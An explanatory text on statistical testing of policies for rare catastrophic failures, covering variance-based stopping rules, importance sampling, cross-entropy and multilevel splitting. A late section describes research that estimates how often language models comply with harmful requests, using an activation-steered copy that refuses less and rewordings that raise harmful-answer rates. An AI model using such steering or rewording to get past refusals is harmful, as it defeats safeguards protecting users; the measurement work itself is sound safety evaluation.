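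For rankings, *Holm's procedure* improves on Bonferroni by giving the error probability of settled pairs to those still open. With three pairs and α = 0.05, each pair starts with 1.67%. Once the tester settles one pair, the other two get 2.5% each, and once the tester settles the second, the last gets the full 5%. The chance of any false announcement still stays at or below α. Only a pair without the announced difference can produce a false announcement, and if there are m such pairs, all m are still open just before the first mistake. Each therefore has a share of at most α/m, so their shares total at most α.

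AnyRank combines this recycling with N-SCORE, so the tester can look at the results after every trial. The shares need not be equal. If simulations or earlier trials suggest that some pairs will be easy to separate, those pairs can start with larger shares so that they are decided early, and their shares then go to harder pairs. The tester has to fix this plan before the first real trial. If the guess about which pairs are easy is wrong, the ranking takes more trials, but the chance of one or more errors in it stays at or below α.

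The method also chooses which policy to run next. It tends to pick policies in unsettled pairs with large shares, favouring the one with fewer trials so far, but it chooses partly at random so that it doesn't ignore the others. If B is better than A and C is better than B, then C must be better than A, so that pair needs no test of its own. The tester can stop at any time and report whatever part of the ranking is settled. Badithela and colleagues report that AnyRank needs up to 50% fewer trials on hardware than earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee.

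## Why do variance-based rules fail for rare catastrophes?

The stopping rules described so far estimate a policy's variance from the scores it has already produced. This works when a few hundred trials include every kind of outcome that matters to the average. In the invented example of the cautious and the fast policy, the event that makes the fast policy worse occurs in only one trial in 10,000, so most short tests don't include it.

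### The fast policy under a plug-in rule

The fast policy scores 1 in about 80% of trials, 0 in about 20%, and −10,000 in one trial out of 10,000, so its value is about −0.2. Its variance is the average squared score minus the square of the value:

0.8 × 1² + 0.0001 × (−10,000)² − (−0.2)² ≈ 10,001

The catastrophe contributes 10,000 of the variance, and everything else contributes less than 1. But until a catastrophe happens, the scores look like those of a pass/fail test with a success rate of 0.8, so the sample variance is about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

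Suppose a tester wants to estimate the value to within 0.05 at 95% confidence and uses a plug-in variance rule, which treats the sample variance as the true one. With a sample variance of 0.16, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.16/0.05², or about 246 trials. With the true variance, it gives 15.4 million. The chance that 246 trials include no catastrophe is 0.9999^246, or 97.6%.

| | No catastrophe in 246 trials | One catastrophe in 246 trials | True figures |
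|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 97.6% | 2.4% | |
| Average score | 0.80 | −39.9 | −0.2 |
| Variance | 0.16 | about 407,000 | about 10,000 |
| Trials required by the formula | 246 | 625 million | 15.4 million |

In the first column, the tester stops and reports a value of 0.80 with a margin of 0.05, although the true value is one point lower. The procedure was supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time but is wrong about 97.6% of the time. In the second column, the tester at least knows that something is badly wrong, but the estimates are far too low.

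The sample variance is unbiased. If thousands of testers each ran 246 trials, their sample variances would average about 10,000, but nearly all would be near 0.16 and a few would be in the hundreds of thousands.

The rule also assigns fewer trials to the more dangerous policy. The cautious policy succeeds half the time, so its sample variance is about 0.25 and the formula requires 385 trials. After 631 trials in all, the tester would usually conclude that the fast policy is better by 0.3 per trial, when it is actually worse by 0.7.

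Raising the minimum number of trials helped in Mnih's experiments but does little here. With a minimum of 500 trials, 95% of tests would still contain no catastrophe, and with 10,000 trials, 37% would. It takes 29,956 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe, and even that many would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

### Why the variance is so hard to estimate

The accuracy of a sample variance depends on the *kurtosis*, which measures how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme scores. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

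κ = E[(X − μ)⁴]/σ⁴

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, though some papers subtract 3 to make it 0. Suppose nearly all the variance comes from a loss of size L with probability p. The variance is then about pL² and the average fourth power about pL⁴, so the kurtosis is about pL⁴/(pL²)² = 1/p, regardless of the size of the loss. For the fast policy, the kurtosis is about 10,000.

After n trials, the standard error of the sample variance, as a share of the true variance, is about √((κ − 1)/n). For a standard error of 10%, the tester therefore needs about 100 × (κ − 1) trials:

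| Scores | Kurtosis | Trials to estimate the variance with a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 3 | 200 |
| Fast policy, if it had no catastrophes | 3.25 | 225 |
| Exponential distribution | 9 | 800 |
| Fast policy | about 10,000 | about 1 million |

A million trials of the fast policy contain about 100 catastrophes, which is the number a tester needs to estimate the catastrophe rate with a 10% standard error. Estimating the variance takes practically the same number, because with k catastrophes in n trials, the sample variance is about k × 100,000,000/n, or the observed catastrophe rate multiplied by a constant. A plug-in rule is meant to save trials by measuring the variance first, but here that is as hard as measuring the catastrophe rate.

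### Plug-in rules on heavy-tailed scores

*On Non-Asymptotic Optimal Stopping Criteria in Monte Carlo Simulations*, by Bayer, Hoel and colleagues, examines how a plug-in rule behaves when the tolerance is not extremely small. Their version starts with a small batch of trials and estimates the error probability using the normal approximation with the sample variance. If the estimate is above α, the rule doubles the batch size and draws a fresh batch. Once the estimate is low enough, it draws one more batch of the same size and reports its average.

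Bayer and colleagues use the Berry–Esseen theorem to limit the error of the normal approximation. The theorem bounds the distance between the distribution of an average and the normal curve. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the third moment, the average cubed distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation.

For the fast policy, the third moment is about 1/√p, or 100. With the true variance and 15.4 million trials, the bound adds at most 1.7 percentage points to the permitted error probability of 5%. The normal approximation is therefore a minor problem with that many trials, and nearly all of the failure at 246 trials comes from using the sample variance.

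Bayer and colleagues then tested the rule on four distributions, with tolerances from 0.01 to 0.1 and α from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared it with their own repaired rule and with one by Hickernell and colleagues that needs an upper limit on the kurtosis in advance. The table shows the highest ratio of the actual error probability to α. A ratio above 1 means that the rule erred more often than α allows.

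| Distribution | Kurtosis | Plug-in rule | Repaired rule | Rule given the true kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Exponential | 9 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Normal-inverse Gaussian (skewed, heavy-tailed) | 126 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.0004 |
| Pareto (heavy-tailed) | infinite | 3.5 | 0.69 | not applicable |

The plug-in rule met its guarantee on the first two distributions but not on the two heavy-tailed ones, where very large values are rare but matter a great deal. On the Pareto distribution, it failed when the tolerance was loose and α was much smaller than the tolerance. A loose tolerance lets the rule stop early, before large values have had much chance to appear. In the invented example, the ratio is about 19.5, and with α = 0.05 it could not exceed 20.

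The repair uses the third and fourth moments of the sample as well as the variance. It adds two penalties to the estimated error probability:

1. The Berry–Esseen bound, multiplied by an upper limit on the chance that the sample variance is off by half or more. For a batch of M trials, this limit is 4 × (2/(M − 1) + (κ − 3)/M), or 1 if that is smaller.
2. A milder correction for skewness, multiplied by the remaining probability.

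The rule stops when the total falls below α. If the sample variance is probably accurate, the milder correction dominates and the rule needs few extra trials. In the experiments, the repaired rule stayed within the permitted error on all four distributions and needed only slightly more trials on the Pareto distribution.

This would work for the fast policy if the tester knew the true moments. The repaired rule would start from 32 trials, double each time, and stop at about 17 million. But the repaired rule estimates the moments from the sample, and before the first catastrophe the sample kurtosis is about 3.25. The plug-in rule typically stops doubling at 256 trials and the repaired rule at 512. About 90% of the time, no catastrophe occurs in either the 512 trials that decide when to stop or the 512 that provide the answer, and the repaired rule then also reports about 0.80.

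Pareto scores differ from the fast policy's scores in having no gap between ordinary and extreme values, so moderately large ones appear early and raise the sample moments. The fast policy never scores between 0 and −10,000, so its ordinary trials give no sign of the catastrophe. Bayer and colleagues make an exception for very extreme situations, and they acknowledge that they have not proved the repair reliable, partly because it ignores the correlation between the average and the sample variance.

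Wu and Kawai tested similar rules on lognormal scores, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. In their harder case, the kurtosis was about 13 million. The plug-in rule ran about 12,000 trials on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true average only 83% to 85% of the time, whether the minimum was 20 trials or 1,000. With a Berry–Esseen correction, the intervals contained the true average practically every time, but the rule took about 169,000 trials.

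Some testers use no formula and stop once the running average settles. Wu and Kawai tried a rule of this kind, which stops when one more trial would probably change the average very little. Even on exponential scores, it stopped after about 129 trials and was within the tolerance only 74% of the time. One more trial changes the average less as the test goes on, whether or not the average is near the true value. The fast policy's average would look settled within a few hundred trials and then fall by about 10 points if a catastrophe came at trial 1,000.

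### Bounds that use the true range

The range term in an empirical Bernstein bound allows for scores that have not appeared yet, and here the range is 10,001. After 246 trials without a catastrophe, the estimated value is 0.80, with a two-sided 95% margin of about 499. This interval contains the true value, −0.2, but is too wide to be useful.

To bring the range term down to 0.05, the tester needs

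3 × 10,001 × ln(60)/0.05 ≈ 2.5 million trials

The term with the standard deviation must also fit within the tolerance, and by then the sample standard deviation will be close to its true value of 100. Together, the two terms require about 37.5 million trials, or 205 years at 500 trials a day. Measuring the variance still greatly reduces the number of trials, since Hoeffding's bound, which uses only the range, would require 74 billion.

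The guarantee holds only if R covers every score that could occur, including those that never have, so the tester can't safely substitute the observed range. The scores so far all lie between 0 and 1, and with R = 1 the bound reaches a margin of 0.05 after about 950 trials. But 91% of tests of that length contain no catastrophe, and the tester then reports 0.80 again. Overstating the range to be safe adds many more trials. If the worst possible loss were set at a million instead of 10,000, the range term alone would take about 250 million trials to shrink to 0.05.

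A tester who only wants to choose between the two policies can accept a much wider margin, because their values differ by 0.7. With the true variances, the fixed-size formula for comparisons gives 7.85 × (10,001 + 0.25)/0.7², or about 160,000 trials of each policy. The fast policy's trials would include about 16 catastrophes.

### Relative error on a record without failures

EBStop can't stop before the first failure if the tester uses it to estimate a failure rate to within a fraction ε of its true value, say 10%. A failure scores 1 and a success 0, so the average and the lower bound L both stay at 0 until something fails. The upper bound U keeps shrinking but never reaches 0, so the stopping condition, (1 + ε)L ≥ (1 − ε)U, can't hold until then.

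Variance-based rules fail here because the tester asks for a relative error, and 10% of an unknown rate that may be 0 is not a usable tolerance. Mnih and colleagues assume that the true average is not 0, because otherwise their rule, EBStop, might never stop. After a million failure-free trials, EBStop's upper bound on the failure rate is just under 0.0001. A tester who only wanted to certify that the rate is below 0.0001 could stop, but one who wanted a relative error of 10% would have to continue. If a policy fails once in 10,000 trials on average, EBStop with α = 0.05 would need roughly 100 million trials to estimate the rate to within 10%.

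### Losses without a known limit

All these bounds require the tester to specify the worst possible score. Sometimes nobody can, for instance when an accident might injure one person or set fire to a whole building. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no rule can make up for not knowing the worst possible score.

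Their theorem concerns a collection of possible score distributions with three properties:

1. Every distribution in the collection has a finite mean.
2. Every number is the mean of some distribution in the collection.
3. If two distributions belong to the collection, so does any mixture of them, in which each trial comes from one distribution with a fixed probability and otherwise from the other.

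The theorem applies to the collection of all distributions with finite variance. If a test of whether the mean equals a particular number wrongly rejects with probability at most α for every distribution in this collection, then its power is also at most α, whatever the true distribution is. A tester could do as well by ignoring the trials and rejecting at random with probability α.

The proof adds to a harmless policy a disaster so rare that it is unlikely to occur in the trials. Suppose the harmless policy has a value of 0.8 and the rule uses a million trials. The changed policy is the same, except that each trial has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a loss of a billion. This lowers the value by about 1, to −0.2. But a million trials of the changed policy have a 99.9% chance of containing no such loss, in which case they look exactly like trials of the harmless one. If the rule has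 an 80% chance of certifying that the harmless policy's value is above 0.5, it therefore has at least a 79.9% chance of wrongly certifying the same for the changed policy.

A longer test does not help, because for any number of trials there is a rarer and larger loss that it would probably miss. A flexible stopping time does not help either, because a rule that eventually stops will almost always do so within some finite number of trials, and the same argument applies to that number. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) describes the theorem for sampling plans that may be sequential and randomized. The notes also cover quantities that cannot be negative, such as losses, for which no finite sample gives a useful upper limit on the mean without further restrictions.

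If losses cannot be negative but have no known upper limit, a tester may be able to show that a policy is bad, but can never show from its scores alone that its average loss is low enough. Large losses that have already occurred can prove that the average is high because later losses cannot fall below zero to offset them.

### What a limit on the variance or kurtosis restores

The tester can still get a guarantee by knowing something that rules out the hidden disaster. The simplest substitute for a known range is an upper limit σ² on the true variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of n scores then misses the true mean by more than ε with probability at most σ²/(nε²), whatever the shape of the distribution. Running n = σ²/(αε²) trials therefore keeps this probability at or below α.

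The table compares what different kinds of knowledge are worth for estimating the fast policy's value to within 0.05 at 95% confidence:

| Known before the trials | Method | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a finite variance | none possible | no number is enough |
| Range of 10,001 | Hoeffding | 74 billion |
| Range of 10,001 | empirical Bernstein | about 37.5 million |
| Variance of at most 10,001 | Chebyshev | 80 million |

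The tester may instead know a limit on the kurtosis. Such a limit ensures that the sample variance becomes reliable after a certain number of trials, though it does not fix the scale of the losses. Hickernell and colleagues use this limit in a two-stage rule like Stein's method, but their rule multiplies the first batch's sample variance by a safety factor and computes the final estimate from the second batch alone.

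If the kurtosis is at most 10,000, a tester using a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality needs a first batch of about 1.6 million trials to be 97.5% confident that the true variance is at most twice the sample variance. The second batch is even larger. In the lognormal experiment, Wu and Kawai ran such a rule with the true kurtosis of 13 million but a first batch of 30 trials. Its intervals contained the true average only 74% of the time, because 30 trials are far too few to estimate the variance of such scores.

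A limit on the kurtosis also limits how rare the dominant danger can be. A loss with probability p that dominates the variance produces a kurtosis of about 1/p, so if the kurtosis is at most 10,000, no loss much rarer than one in 10,000 can dominate the variance. Failure-free trials can't establish the kurtosis limit. Like a limit on the worst loss, it has to come from an understanding of the system.

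### Medians of averages

Some statistical methods for heavy-tailed scores keep one extreme value from distorting the estimate. In *median-of-means*, the tester divides the trials into equal groups, averages each group, and reports the median of those averages. When the extreme value is a rare catastrophe, this method can discard the evidence the tester needs.

If a tester runs 11,000 trials of the fast policy in 11 groups of 1,000, about one catastrophe is likely. A group with one catastrophe averages about −9.2, while the others average near 0.8. The median of these averages stays near 0.8 unless at least six of the 11 groups contain a catastrophe, which happens in about two of every 10,000 tests. The tester may therefore see a catastrophe and still report a value of 0.80.

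With groups of 1,000, adding more groups makes this wrong answer more certain, because 90% of groups contain no catastrophe. The guarantee for median-of-means applies only when the groups are large enough for most of their averages to be accurate. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a group of 4σ²/ε² trials (about 16 million) is within 0.05 of the true value at least three quarters of the time. The tester has to know the true variance to choose that group size.

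### Where variance-based rules work well

The sample variance is still reasonable to use for ordinary testing. If a robot scores between 0 and 1 on folding a towel, and a ruined towel is the worst that can happen, a rare failure cannot change the average score much. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials changes the average by at most 0.001, even if testing misses it.

Testers can make a quick check before trusting a plug-in rule. By the rule of three, after n trials the probability of any kind of outcome that has not yet occurred is below 3/n at 95% confidence. Such outcomes could therefore change the average by up to 3R/n, where R is the range of possible outcomes. If 3R/n is well below the tolerance, the unseen part of the distribution matters little. With a tolerance of 0.05, 3R/n falls to the tolerance after 60 trials when R = 1, and after about 600,000 trials when R = 10,001. At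 the 246 trials that the plug-in rule gave for the fast policy, 3R/n is below 0.05 only if R is about 4 or less.

Stronger guarantees can require unnecessary trials when ordinary variation dominates. In Wu and Kawai's experiment with exponential scores, the plug-in rule took 431 trials on average and was within the tolerance 95.7% of the time, against a target of 95%. The rules based on kurtosis and on the Berry–Esseen theorem were within the tolerance at least 99.9% of the time, but took about 2,200 and 1,900 trials, respectively.

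Mnih and colleagues also tested EBGStop on a practical task, as part of FilterBoost, a method that trains a classifier on samples from a large data set instead of the whole set. On both data sets, EBGStop needed fewer samples than two rules based on Hoeffding's bound, and the resulting classifiers differed in accuracy by no more than 0.2%. The loss from a wrong prediction was limited in these experiments, and no single example could outweigh thousands of others.

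### Certifying catastrophes separately

The fast policy is hard to evaluate because its score combines two quantities with very different scales. A tester can measure ordinary performance and the catastrophe rate separately, then combine the results:

1. Before the trials, decide which outcomes count as catastrophes and what average penalty C they deserve.
2. Score all other outcomes between 0 and 1, and calculate a lower limit, v, on the average ordinary score.
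3. Certify that the catastrophe rate is below a target p0, for example with a zero-failure test.
4. Conclude that the policy's value is at least (1 − p0) × v − p0 × C.

If the error probabilities of the two limits add up to α, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most α, even if both limits come from the same trials.

Suppose a developer removes the cause of the fast policy's catastrophes, and the new version still succeeds 80% of the time. To show that it is worth more than the cautious policy's 0.5, with α = 0.05 split equally between two bounds, the tester needs about 125,000 trials without a catastrophe. By then Hoeffding's bound puts the ordinary success rate above 0.796, and the zero-failure test puts the catastrophe rate just below the break-even rate of 0.00003.

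The tester can split the error probability unequally. Wu and Kawai describe a rule for estimating several averages at once that adjusts each average's share to the data. In experiments on queues, it needed 13% to 40% fewer samples than equal shares did. Here the ordinary success rate is easy to measure, so the tester can plan to give it an error probability of only 0.1% and leave 4.9% for the catastrophe rate, which lowers the requirement to about 103,000 trials.

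The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas needs about the same number of trials without separating the scores. To keep the wealth from falling below zero after a catastrophe, the gambler must bet so little that each trial adds only about 0.003% to the wealth on average, so reaching a wealth of 20 takes about 100,000 trials. Separating the scores therefore does not reduce the number of trials below the lower limit for certificates. It replaces estimating the exact value, which would take tens of millions of trials, with testing whether catastrophes are rare enough.

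It also works when the losses have no known limit. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so its rate lies between 0 and 1, and Bahadur and Savage's theorem does not apply. The tester still has to assume an average penalty to turn the rate into a value, but that assumption is now explicit. Someone who thinks a catastrophe deserves a penalty of 50,000 can recalculate the value from the same certificate. If catastrophes vary greatly in severity, the tester can certify each severity class against its own target, with the strictest target for the worst class.

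The original fast policy would almost certainly fail this test. Its chance of completing 125,000 trials without a catastrophe is about four in a million, and its first catastrophe would come after about 10,000 trials on average, or 20 days at 500 trials a day. The full test would take 250 days for the improved version. The cautious policy would need a similar test if its trial record were the only evidence of its safety. The 385 trials that measure its success rate show only that its catastrophe rate is below about 0.8%, so the claim that it never causes a catastrophe needs other evidence, such as a mechanical limit on its speed.

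## Can rare failures be measured with fewer trials?

A tester who has some idea where failures happen can run most of the trials in dangerous situations, then correct for those situations being less common in real use. The number of trials this saves depends on how accurate that idea is.

### Finding failures and measuring their rate

*Adversarial search* looks for inputs that make a policy fail. A program may change a prompt word by word, or move a simulated pedestrian closer to a car, and keep any change that brings the policy nearer to failure. This is often the quickest way to find a fault, but it does not give a failure rate, because the number of failures found depends mostly on how long the search runs.

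Jones and colleagues point out that a search can mislead by finding failures so unlikely that no user would ever encounter them. It can also miss common failures because it changed the wrong part of the input or stopped at an input that wasn't the worst case. To estimate a failure rate from the results, the tester also needs to know how likely each situation is in real use.

### Importance sampling

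Let P(x) be the probability that a trial in real use starts in situation x. In *importance sampling*, the tester draws situations from another distribution, Q, which favours the dangerous ones. With f(x) = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated failure rate after n trials is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ f(x_i) × P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

The ratio P/Q is the *weight* of a trial. If a situation is 100 times as common in the test as in real use, a failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average because situation x comes up in the test with probability Q(x) and has weight P(x)/Q(x), and multiplying the two gives P(x), its probability in real use.

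This works only if Q(x) is above zero for every situation in which the policy can fail, because weighting the results cannot account for failures that the test can never produce.

If the situation alone determines the outcome, the ideal distribution is Q*(x) = P(x)f(x)/p, which draws only failures, in proportion to their probability in real use. Every weight then equals p, so a single trial gives the exact answer. But the tester would need to know p and all the failures beforehand, so practical methods approximate Q*. If a policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails in the same situation, the best Q is proportional to P(x) times the square root of the failure rate in that situation.

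### How the saving depends on where the failures are

The fast policy from the earlier example causes a catastrophe with probability p = 0.0001. Suppose someone stands close to the machine in 1% of trials, and all the catastrophes happen in those trials. The catastrophe rate in those trials is then 0.01. Estimating p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about a million ordinary trials, but 9,900 trials with someone close by, about 100 times fewer.

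The saving is much smaller if some catastrophes happen elsewhere. Let w be the share of situations in a region and r the failure rate there. The best plan divides the trials between the regions in proportion to w√(r(1 − r)), and the total number needed is

n = (Σ w√(r(1 − r)))²/(0.1p)²

| Share of failures in the known 1% | Best share of trials there | Total trials | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
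| 100% | 100% | 9,900 | 101-fold |
| 99% | 50% | 39,400 | 25-fold |
| 90% | 23% | 167,000 | 6-fold |
| 50% | 9% | 599,000 | 1.7-fold |

When the region holds 90% of the failures, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the other 10%. The plan puts about 129,000 trials outside the region, and these produce only one or two failures on average. Putting 90% of the trials inside the region and 10% outside, in proportion to the failures, would save no trials compared with ordinary sampling.

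Importance sampling does not reduce the number of catastrophes either. The 9,900 trials near people include about 99 catastrophes, as many as a million ordinary trials would. The method is therefore useful for dangerous failures mainly in simulators and software.

Testing only the situations where failures can happen can also reduce the number of trials needed to certify a failure rate, but only if the tester can justify the assumption about where failures happen. If every catastrophe requires a person nearby, and a person is nearby in 1% of situations, an overall target rate of 0.00003 corresponds to 0.003 in those situations, and 998 failure-free trials are enough instead of about 100,000. Without that assumption, the tester also has to rule out catastrophes in the other 99% of situations, which takes almost 99,000 more failure-free trials.

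### When the test misses a type of failure

Suppose the tester believes that the 1% region holds all the failures, but it holds only a tenth of them. In 100,000 trials there, about 100 fail. The tester reports a failure rate of 0.00001 with a standard error of 0.000001. The true rate is 0.0001, so the estimate is off by about 90 standard errors.

Both numbers are too small because the missed failures add nothing to the estimate or to the sample variance behind the standard error. More trials in the same region would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. The same thing can happen when Q is above zero everywhere but very small for one type of failure. The estimate is then correct on average over many tests, but nearly every test misses that type and gives an estimate that is too low.

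The usual protection is *defensive mixing*, in which the tester draws a fixed share h of the trials from real use. Q(x) is then at least hP(x), so no weight can exceed 1/h. With h = 0.1, 10,000 of 100,000 trials come from real use, and these contain an average of 0.9 failures of the missed kind. One such failure has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate from 0.00001 to about 0.00011.

There is still about a 41% chance that none appears, in which case the tester reports roughly the same wrong answer as before. Mixing limits the error from a bad guess to failures that 10,000 ordinary trials would miss. A larger h gives more protection but leaves fewer trials for the dangerous situations.

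### The cross-entropy method

Testers often do not know where the failures are, and the *cross-entropy method* learns it from the trials themselves. Kim and colleagues describe each situation by several parameters, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem, and proceed as follows:

1. Start by drawing every value of each parameter equally often.
2. Run a batch of trials and keep the failures.
3. Give each failure its weight, P/Q, to correct for the way the test drew it.
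4. For each parameter, calculate the weighted share of failures that had each value.
5. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares, so that a few chance failures cannot change them too much.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times, mix in ordinary trials, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

For example, one parameter in their tests was a fraction with 31 possible values, and a single value accounted for 82% of one model's failures. If every batch measured that 82% share correctly, the method would raise that value's probability from 3% to about 55% in ten rounds.

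The method uses observed failures to update its sampling probabilities. With p = 0.0001, a batch of 500 trials contains no failures 95% of the time, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For rarer failures, testers can score each trial by how close it came to failing, start with the worst near misses, and require trials to come closer to failure in each round. This version also adjusts each parameter separately, so it can waste trials when failures require a particular combination of values.

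### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. If one trial in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through four levels, the probability of the last is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. The adaptive version sets the levels as it goes:

1. Run N trials drawn from real use and score how close each came to failure.
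2. Set the first level at the score that the worst tenth reached, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random. Accept only changes that keep it at or above the level, and choose among them so that the copies follow the real-use distribution for such trials.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches failure.
6. Multiply the shares that survived at each level.

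In the ideal case, where the changes make the copies independent of one another, four levels of one tenth each give a relative standard error of about √(36/N). A relative standard error of 10% takes N = 3,600, or 14,400 trials across the four levels, instead of a million. In practice, each copy usually needs many changes before it differs enough from the others, and every change requires another trial.

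Splitting depends on a score that rises gradually as a trial approaches failure. The fast policy's scores don't work for this because they jump from 0 or 1 to −10,000, so the tester would have to record something else, such as the distance to the nearest person. Splitting can also miss a type of failure if the trials that would lead to it score low at an early level. The tester discards those trials, and the final estimate may reflect only the other types.

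### Language models on arithmetic templates

Kim and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on three small language models doing school arithmetic. They wrote nine problem templates and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. A trial counted as a failure if a majority vote among several answers to the same problem was wrong or tied. Generating new answers for every trial would have been impractical, so they stored 16 to 40 answers per problem and drew the votes from those.

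The failures were concentrated on particular input values. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. In one case it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, occurred when the water term of the ratio was 1, often because the model converted cups into teaspoons without being asked to. On a template about harvesting fruit, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved a field with an area of 35.

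To measure the saving, the researchers counted the trials needed for a 99% confidence interval of the same width with and without importance sampling. The table gives examples for votes among 16 answers (24 for gpt-oss-20b), with 10% ordinary trials mixed in:

| Model | Topic of the template | Estimated failure rate | Reduction in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 0.095% | 156-fold |
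| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fruit harvest | 0.31% | 17-fold |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fish | 0.061% | 16-fold |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fish | 0.017% | 3.6-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 2.6% | none |

The 156-fold reduction is exceptional. The median reduction was about 4.6-fold across the 17 combinations of model and template with results at these settings. The 156-fold reduction also fell to 2.8-fold with 8 answers per vote and practically disappeared with 4. Voting over more answers removes random errors and leaves the ones a model makes on the same problems every time, which are the easiest to target. Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective without voting, and most people use language models without it.

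Each reduction is also the best result from many combinations of batch size and total sample size. Someone testing a new model would have to choose both sizes without knowing which combination works best.

The measurements distinguished models that would look equal on an ordinary test. On the fish template, with votes among 16 answers, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. Seven of the 17 rates were between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the rest were higher. None was near the 0.001% required for "five nines" of reliability.

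For nine of the 27 combinations of model and template, the researchers found no failures among 100,000 problems and left them out of the comparison of savings. Testers most need help in these cases, but the cross-entropy method had no failures to learn from. The paper gives an upper limit of 0.00053% on their failure rates, calculated as if a million draws were fresh trials. The draws reused stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so they contain less information than a million fresh trials would.

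These results do not show that the method would save as many trials in open-ended use. The templates gave every problem a known probability and a correct answer that a formula could calculate. Nobody knows the probabilities of the requests people will send to a chatbot, and a tester who uses the wrong P(x) gets the wrong weights. The savings also required failures to cluster on a few values of a few parameters, which may not happen with free text.

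### Harmful answers to a single request

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by sending each of 313 harmful requests to five models, 10,000 times per model. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

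Here the known distribution P is the original model's distribution over answers, which its parameters determine. For Q, the researchers used an altered copy of the model that refuses less often. They averaged the model's internal activations over safe examples and over unsafe examples, then added a multiple of the difference to the copy's activations as it ran. Each answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

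An answer has many words, so small differences between the two models can multiply into extreme weights. The researchers therefore mixed the original model's probabilities into the copy's at each step, and switched back to the original after a certain number of steps. Mixing ensures the copy can produce every answer the original can, but it caps the weight at each step, not over the whole answer. With 10% mixing, the largest possible weight grows tenfold with every step before the switch.

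The researchers used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to set the strength of the alteration, the mixing and the switching point. On most requests, 1,000 answers from the altered copy gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. The paper reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall, and estimating rates near 0.0001 from 500 answers. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary answers excluded requests where none of those answers was harmful, so it does not test the altered copy on the smallest rates.

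A precise failure rate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to the rate for another. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%. Testers also need access to the model's weights so they can alter it. Another language model judges which answers are harmful, and importance sampling does not correct its mistakes.

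### Events rarer than one in 100,000

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up an early benchmark for much rarer events. They gave random text to language models with one, two or four layers, tiny by current standards, and asked how often a model would rate a particular word fragment as the most likely to come next. They chose fragments with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured with about 4.3 billion inputs, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

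Wu and Hilton's importance sampling searched for texts that would produce the fragment. An alternative, *activation extrapolation*, used random texts without a search. One version split the model's internal activations into two parts and combined each first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but they warned that it is likely to return zero when the search finds no text that produces the event.

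*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses the same benchmark and finds that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

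The 2026 paper adds a form of multilevel splitting that works on activations instead of text. The method fits a distribution to the activations just before the model's output, and its levels measure how far the target fragment is behind the model's first choice. Its estimates centred more closely on the true values than those from activation extrapolation, but individual errors varied more. Splitting therefore did as well or better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and activation extrapolation did better when underestimates counted much more.

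Even the true values were uncertain for events this rare. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. The methods' errors were larger, with a typical spread between a factor of 4 and a factor of over 1,000. The splitting method may also find activations that no text could produce, and its fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail. The paper therefore presents its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certificates.

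### Certifying safe starting states

Engineers often use a simplified model of a machine to calculate a set of starting states from which its controller should keep it safe. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) tests such a set in a more realistic simulator to find an upper limit on the probability that a state drawn from the set leads to a failure.

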